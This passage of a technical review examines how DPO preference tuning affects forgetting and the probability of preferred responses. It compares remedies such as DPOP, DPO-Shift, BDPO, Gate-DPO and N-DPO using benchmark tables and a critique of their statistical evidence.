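Shenfeld and colleagues included a method similar to DPO. They compared four classes of training, according to whether the model learned from its own current samples (on-policy) or from fixed data, and whether the loss pushed down bad answers. DPO on a fixed dataset belongs to the class that uses fixed data and pushes down bad answers. The on-policy methods caused less forgetting and a smaller KL shift, whether or not they pushed down bad answers. DPO on fixed pairs is therefore likely to cause more forgetting than online reinforcement learning at the same task accuracy. The result doesn't show how much forgetting a particular DPO run will cause, which also depends on β, the data and the number of steps.

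In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give evidence from larger models that on-policy data is important. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They recorded the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the average drop on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. The average drop was again smaller with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

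Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning had little effect on this trade-off, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. β, which serves the same purpose in DPO, may therefore not prevent forgetting by itself.

The source of the training data mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written still caused substantial forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting considerably. Many DPO datasets resemble the first setup, because a model writes all the responses once, before training. DPO might also benefit from fresh pairs, but *Retaining by Doing* tested fresh answers with supervised fine-tuning, whose loss has no rejected response.

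Preference tuning also lacks the clear boundary between old and new tasks that both studies rely on. UltraFeedback prompts cover many subjects, so a developer can't easily choose "new task" prompts for measuring KL or unrelated benchmarks for measuring forgetting. The curve relating KL to forgetting comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, so the developer can't use it to convert a KL of 5 in another model into lost benchmark points. The developer still has to run the benchmarks on both the reference model and the policy.

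## What happens when training keeps preferred responses probable?

A low chosen gain might make a model's answers worse, or it might only accompany other changes that do. Researchers have altered the DPO loss in several ways to keep chosen responses probable. If a low chosen gain causes harm, preventing it should improve the answers. This test is imperfect because every new loss also changes the margin gain, the distance from the reference or the strength of training.

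### Two early remedies

The first remedies date from 2024. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen gain is negative. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its formula, which in terms of the gains is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_c - G_r - \lambda \max(0,\,-G_c)\,]\big)$$

The positive number λ sets the size of the penalty. The loss is the same as DPO's while the chosen gain is positive, but a negative chosen gain is multiplied by 1 + λ. The loss can still improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls fast enough. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy with a chosen gain of −10 and a rejected gain of −30 has a loss of 0.31, below the starting value of 0.69.

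Several other groups added the log-likelihood term of supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

DPO's push on the chosen response weakens as the margin gain grows, but the push from the added term stays at α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added push is 20 times DPO's at the start. Cho and colleagues warn that it can dominate training and move the policy far from the reference. Their calculation uses the total log-probability of the response. If a developer instead averages the added term over 500 tokens, its weight is only 0.002, a twenty-fifth of DPO's initial push, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing whether the term is summed or averaged.

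A Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained with each loss for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less probable. Adding a log-likelihood term, or using DPOP, made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. But the added term pushed the chosen response's probability towards 1, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew large, as it did with DPO. The DPOP policy stayed much closer to the reference model.

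### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected gain by a factor f between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_c - f\,G_r\,]\big)$$

The bracket equals f × (margin gain) + (1 − f) × (chosen gain), so the method optimises a weighted average of the two gains. At f = 0.95, the chosen gain has a weight of 5 per cent.

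The earlier gradient example shows the cost. There, the chosen response's gradient had length 1, the rejected response's had length 2, and their dot product was 1.6. Changing f gives the following results for one small step, in units of the step size:

| f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
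| 0.75 | −0.20 | −1.40 | +1.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

A smaller f helps keep the chosen response probable but slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off follows from the signs of two gradient terms, and they measured both on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In 71.4 per cent of pairs, the two gradients had a positive dot product, so a smaller f would help the chosen response. In 81.7 per cent, a smaller f would slow the margin's growth. When they tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. This is because the weighted average gives the chosen gain a negative weight when f is above 1, so the policy can lower the loss by making both responses less probable by the same amount.

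On held-out chosen responses from UltraFeedback, perplexity was 4.475 with f = 0.95 and 18.996 with DPO. This is a difference of about 1.45 log units per token, or 145 over a response of 100 tokens. If low probability of chosen responses were harmful in itself, a change of this size should make the answers visibly better. These are the scores on MT-Bench, the test of multi-turn conversation, with GPT-4o as the judge:

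| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.640 | 5.880 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| f = 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |

At f = 0.95, neither model scored higher than with DPO. Some other settings did better, including schedules that change f during training, the best of which gave Qwen a score of 7.044. But only seven of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and only three for Qwen, and the best of 16 scores would probably exceed a single DPO score even if f had no effect. The decline in scores at low f is clearer because it appears in both models. Protecting the chosen response too much prevents the policy from learning the preference.

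Yang and colleagues also had a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters compare answers from the two methods, and DPO-Shift consistently won when f was near 1. However, they gave the judge the dataset's reference answer and told it to consider which answer was closer to that reference in meaning. This favors a policy that gives higher probability to the dataset's chosen responses, so the result is weaker evidence of general quality than a comparison without a reference answer would be.

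### Limiting the credit for suppression

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how far a fall in the rejected response can improve the loss. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_c - \log(\lambda e^{G_r} + 1 - \lambda)\,]\big)$$

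Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the policy's share of the mixture. At λ = 0.5, the logarithm can't fall below −0.69, however improbable the rejected response becomes. Any further improvement in the loss has to come from the chosen response.

This guarantees that, for a single pair, the policy's probability of the chosen response never drops below 1 − λ times the reference model's if the loss falls at every step. The bracket is zero at the start, and the loss is below its initial value only if the bracket is positive, so the chosen gain must exceed the logarithm. At λ = 0.5, the chosen gain therefore stays above −0.69. The same limit holds for the average chosen gain over many training pairs because the loss is a convex function of the bracket, but the gain on some pairs can fall lower.

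Even with this guarantee, the policy can move far from the reference. For a single pair, the BDPO loss is lowest when the policy always generates the chosen response, which would be memorisation.

Cho and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Each score comes from one training run.

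| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + log-likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scores slightly higher than the other methods in every column. Its IFEval lead over DPO is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which is nearly 2 points with 541 prompts. The other two remedies made the chosen response more probable in the small training experiment, but DPOP scored slightly below DPO on the larger model, and training with the added log-likelihood term gave a lower mathematics score than DPO.

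At the start of training, BDPO with λ = 0.5 and DPO-Shift with f = 0.5 both halve the push on the rejected response. Yet DPO-Shift scored lowest on MT-Bench with f = 0.5, while BDPO scored highest on both of its benchmarks with λ = 0.5. The two methods were tested on different models and also on different tasks, with DPO-Shift tested on conversation and BDPO on answers that a program can check.

### A gate that depends on perplexity

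Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push only on rejected responses that are already improbable. Their loss has the same form as DPO-Shift, except that each pair has its own factor g, which changes during training:

$$L_{\text{Gate-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_c - g\,G_r\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

In the main version, s is 1 divided by the policy's perplexity on the rejected response. The gate is almost fully open (0.99) at a perplexity of 5, half open at 10 and nearly closed (0.08) at 20. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and at its default settings the gate never falls below 0.44.

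The table below applies all these brackets to the two policies from the earlier example, which have the same margin gain and so the same DPO loss.

| Loss | Gains of +2 and −3 | Gains of −10 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| DPOP, λ = 1 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 2.64 | −9.31 |
| Gate-DPO, gate half open | 3.50 | −2.50 |

A higher number means a lower loss. DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 gives the two policies nearly the same loss, while DPOP, BDPO and the half-open gate all give the second policy a higher loss than the model had before preference tuning.

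Mouiche and Bahi measured the resulting gains for Pythia-410M on the dialogue dataset. "Δ Others" is the change in the log-probability of unrelated responses. Cal-DPO, another variant in the comparison, pulls the chosen and rejected rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Δ Chosen | Δ Margin | Δ Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
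| IPO | −0.95 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, perplexity version | +1.17 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, percentile version | +1.30 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

The gate made the chosen gain positive and prevented most of the fall in the probability of unrelated responses, but it reduced the margin by about 40 per cent. Cal-DPO achieved nearly the same result without a gate. DPO-Shift had little effect here, although it greatly changed the perplexity of chosen responses in its own paper.

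The gate also made the chosen gain positive in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence on answer quality is much weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated versions of Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B on 30 prompts. The gated versions came out ahead in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent. With 30 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 32 results also share prompts and models, so they are far from independent.

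These comparisons unintentionally test the causal claim. Under plain DPO, LLaMA-7B's chosen gain was +1.13 on UltraFeedback and −0.06 on the dialogue data, so the gate had almost no displacement to prevent. Judges still preferred the gated versions of that model. If the preference is real, at least part of it must come from something other than preventing displacement.

One possible explanation is that the gate makes training stronger. It reduces the effective margin, so the loss takes longer to level off and the policy continues to receive a strong push towards the chosen response. For Pythia-410M on the dialogue data, the average strength of this push fell by 43.5 per cent during DPO but by only 24.8 per cent with the gate. A longer DPO run or a different β might therefore be a fairer comparison than DPO with the same settings.

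### Which tokens carry the change?

The chosen gain is a sum over tokens, and it matters whether many of them change slightly or a few change a lot. Im, Danieli and colleagues examined this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest fall in each response was typically around 10.

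Im and colleagues conclude that a few outlier tokens account for a large part of displacement, and that this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making chosen responses less probable. The policy can avoid a few unusual words and otherwise write much as before.

Their remedy, N-DPO, uses average log-probabilities per token in the DPO loss and adds a penalty. The penalty's length-normalised probability is 1 divided by perplexity, so one can write it as

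$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{1/\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi}(y_c) + 1/\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi}(y_r)}{1/\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c) + 1/\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the inverse perplexities of the chosen and rejected responses add up to the same total as under the reference model. For example, if the reference model's perplexities are 4 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one, the total is 0.45. The policy can raise the rejected response's perplexity to 10 without penalty if it lowers the chosen response's to about 2.9.

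Im and colleagues justify this with an example of three possible responses, where fixing the total probability of two also fixes the probability of the third. The argument doesn't apply to real responses, because two responses of several hundred tokens account for almost none of a model's total probability, and the sum of their inverse perplexities isn't a probability. That sum can stay constant while the policy changes everything else it writes.

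They also argue that the penalty acts mainly on outliers, because a token's gradient is inversely proportional to its probability. This overstates the difference, since the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is only 1 minus its probability. The gradient for a token with a probability of one in a million is about ten times that for a token with a probability of 0.9, not 900,000 times. Less probable tokens do still get larger gradients, and in the experiment the largest falls became much smaller while the overall distribution of token changes stayed about the same.

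Under N-DPO, chosen responses kept roughly their original probability throughout training. The table shows how three models performed after Im and colleagues trained them on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the change from the reference model in average accuracy on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
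|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 18.17 / – | 18.84 / – | 4.50 / – |
| DPO | 23.66 / −2.80 | 21.72 / −3.25 | 8.96 / −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 / −0.98 | 24.97 / +3.04 | 9.88 / +0.72 |
| DPOP | 18.22 / +0.81 | 15.92 / +1.38 | 4.42 / +1.28 |
| DPO + log-likelihood | 20.11 / +3.88 | 4.12 / +0.53 | 2.69 / −4.89 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. For Llama, the paper claims that N-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score is more than 20 per cent higher than DPO's, but the scores in its table give 15 per cent. An ablation in the paper suggests that the penalty has some benefit beyond that of switching to average log-probabilities.

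DPOP and the added log-likelihood term push the chosen response's probability up instead of holding it steady, and they did much worse on AlpacaEval 2. DPOP left all three models at or below the reference model's score. The log-likelihood term reduced Llama's score from 18.84 to 4.12. Methods that prevented a low chosen gain therefore produced both the best and the worst open-ended answers in the table.

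The same penalty had mixed effects on SimPO. It raised OLMo's AlpacaEval 2 score from 5.15 to 8.70, but the model's average drop on the benchmarks grew from 0.73 to 4.81 points. For Llama, it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.2 points and raised the benchmark average by 2.55.

### Factual tasks and open-ended tasks

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the benefit depends on the task. They compared DPO with DPO-PG, a variant that adjusts each update to make chosen responses more probable without making rejected ones more probable. They used each method to train Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27.

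DPO-PG ranked above DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks but generally below it on open-ended instructions. In Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult requests, DPO-PG won 24.0 per cent of the time after training on Magpie-G27, compared with 25.4 to 30.0 per cent for DPO at four values of β. After training on Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG won 19.6 per cent of the time, which was within DPO's range of 18.5 to 23.4 per cent. DPO-PG also had the lowest rating on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, after training on either dataset.

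The size of these effects is uncertain. Won and colleagues summarise the factual results by mean reciprocal rank, which indicates how often a method came first but not by how much. The WildBench gaps are 7 to 19 Elo points, and a player with a 15-point advantage would win only about 52 per cent of games.

To explain the split, Won and colleagues define the differential information distribution. It divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, then rescales the results to add up to one:

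$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Their account compares the entropy of q with that of the reference model. If q has higher entropy, training has spread probability more broadly, and the responses that the reference model favoured have become less probable. These often include the chosen responses, so the chosen gain falls. If q has lower entropy, training has concentrated probability on responses that were already likely. Won and colleagues suggest that general instruction following needs probability to be spread more broadly, because preferences combine many criteria such as style, helpfulness and safety, while questions with one right answer need it to be more concentrated.

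The account is plausible as a description of the tasks, but the entropy of q is a poor test of it. If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so q is uniform and has the highest possible entropy. If training squares every reference probability and rescales the results, the policy becomes much more concentrated, but q is identical to the reference distribution and has the same entropy. A high entropy therefore doesn't show that training has spread probability out. Won and colleagues argue for the relationship qualitatively but don't prove it.

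The measurements are also inconclusive. For Magpie-Pro, the reference model's entropy was 418 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the estimated entropy of the preference distribution was 694 to 882 nats. If DPO had converged, q would match the preference distribution, but the estimated entropy of q for the DPO policies was only 236 to 426 nats. The paper flags the lowest of these four estimates as a possible outlier, but two of the other three are also below 418. By the paper's account, the policies with estimates below 418 should have become more concentrated, yet the log-probability of chosen responses fell during DPO on this dataset.

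The evidence that results differ between tasks is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. In Im and colleagues' experiments, DPOP beat DPO on the benchmarks and lost to it on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models. The likelihood study of the Command R models also found that high likelihood was associated with better factual answers, while open-ended answers were best at intermediate likelihood. DPO-Shift's decline on MT-Bench at low f is also consistent with this difference.

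N-DPO is the main exception because it improved both kinds of score. It kept chosen responses at about their original probability and mainly reduced extreme drops in the probability of single tokens. This suggests that a policy can give good open-ended answers without a low chosen gain. It may only need to be able to move probability away from the exact wording of the chosen responses, which DPOP and a strong log-likelihood term make difficult.

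The DPOP penalty may have mostly prevented the policy from learning, which would explain part of the result more simply. The policy would then keep both the reference model's benchmark accuracy and its weaker open-ended answers. For Mistral, DPOP's AlpacaEval 2 score of 18.22 is almost the same as the reference model's 18.17. But DPOP's benchmark accuracy rose slightly above the reference model's in all three cases, so the policies must have learned something.

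### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

A controlled study from March 2026 compared 20 variants of DPO, training each with five random seeds (numbers that fix chance elements such as data order). None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant amount. This casts serious doubt on the smaller improvements reported for the remedies, because researchers usually try more settings for a new method than for the baseline. DPO-Shift was tested with 16 settings and compared with a single DPO score, and BDPO's lead comes from single runs.

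The null result doesn't prove that the variants are equally good. With five runs per method, a significance test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. If that standard deviation is 1 point, the study would miss many true improvements of 1 point. But a lead of 1 or 2 points in a single run gives little reason to expect a similar lead in repeated runs.

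Larger effects are harder to dismiss as chance, such as the fall in Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score after training with the log-likelihood term, and DPOP's opposite results on benchmarks and open-ended answers in three models. N-DPO also beat DPO by 6.3 benchmark points on Llama, but the DPO run had damaged that model badly, lowering its score on one common-sense reasoning benchmark by 9.6 points. A gentler DPO run might have removed much of the difference.

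Overall, the interventions give little support to the idea that a low chosen gain is harmful in itself. The clearest evidence against it is DPO-Shift at f = 0.95, which reduced perplexity fourfold without improving MT-Bench scores. The evidence for keeping preferred responses probable is stronger on factual and checkable tasks, where BDPO, DPOP and DPO-PG mostly did better than DPO.

### A warning that training has silenced

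In a plain DPO run, the chosen gain gives the developer information that the loss doesn't. The remedies remove this independence. DPO-Shift includes the chosen gain in its objective with a weight of 1 − f, and the log-likelihood term rewards any increase in the gain. With BDPO at λ = 0.5, the fall in the loss guarantees an average chosen gain above −0.69 on the training pairs, whatever has happened to the model's answers.

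A policy can also satisfy such a loss without improving. Suppose a chosen response has 190 tokens of routine wording and ten that carry the answer. If each routine token gains 0.05 log units and each answer token loses 0.5, the chosen gain is +4.5, even though the policy is now less likely to give the right answer. Memorising the training responses also raises the chosen gain.

For the same reason, the lower perplexity of chosen responses under DPO-Shift isn't independent evidence that the answers are better. It confirms only that the method had the effect its loss was designed to produce and that this effect extends to new pairs.

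If a developer trains with BDPO and finds a strongly negative chosen gain on held-out pairs, either the protection of preferred responses hasn't carried over to new prompts or the calculation contains an error. A good value is weak evidence, so the developer also needs measurements that the loss doesn't target, such as the probability of unrelated responses. In Mouiche and Bahi's results, IPO brought the chosen gain to within 1 log unit of zero, but the log-probability of unrelated responses still fell by 7.82.
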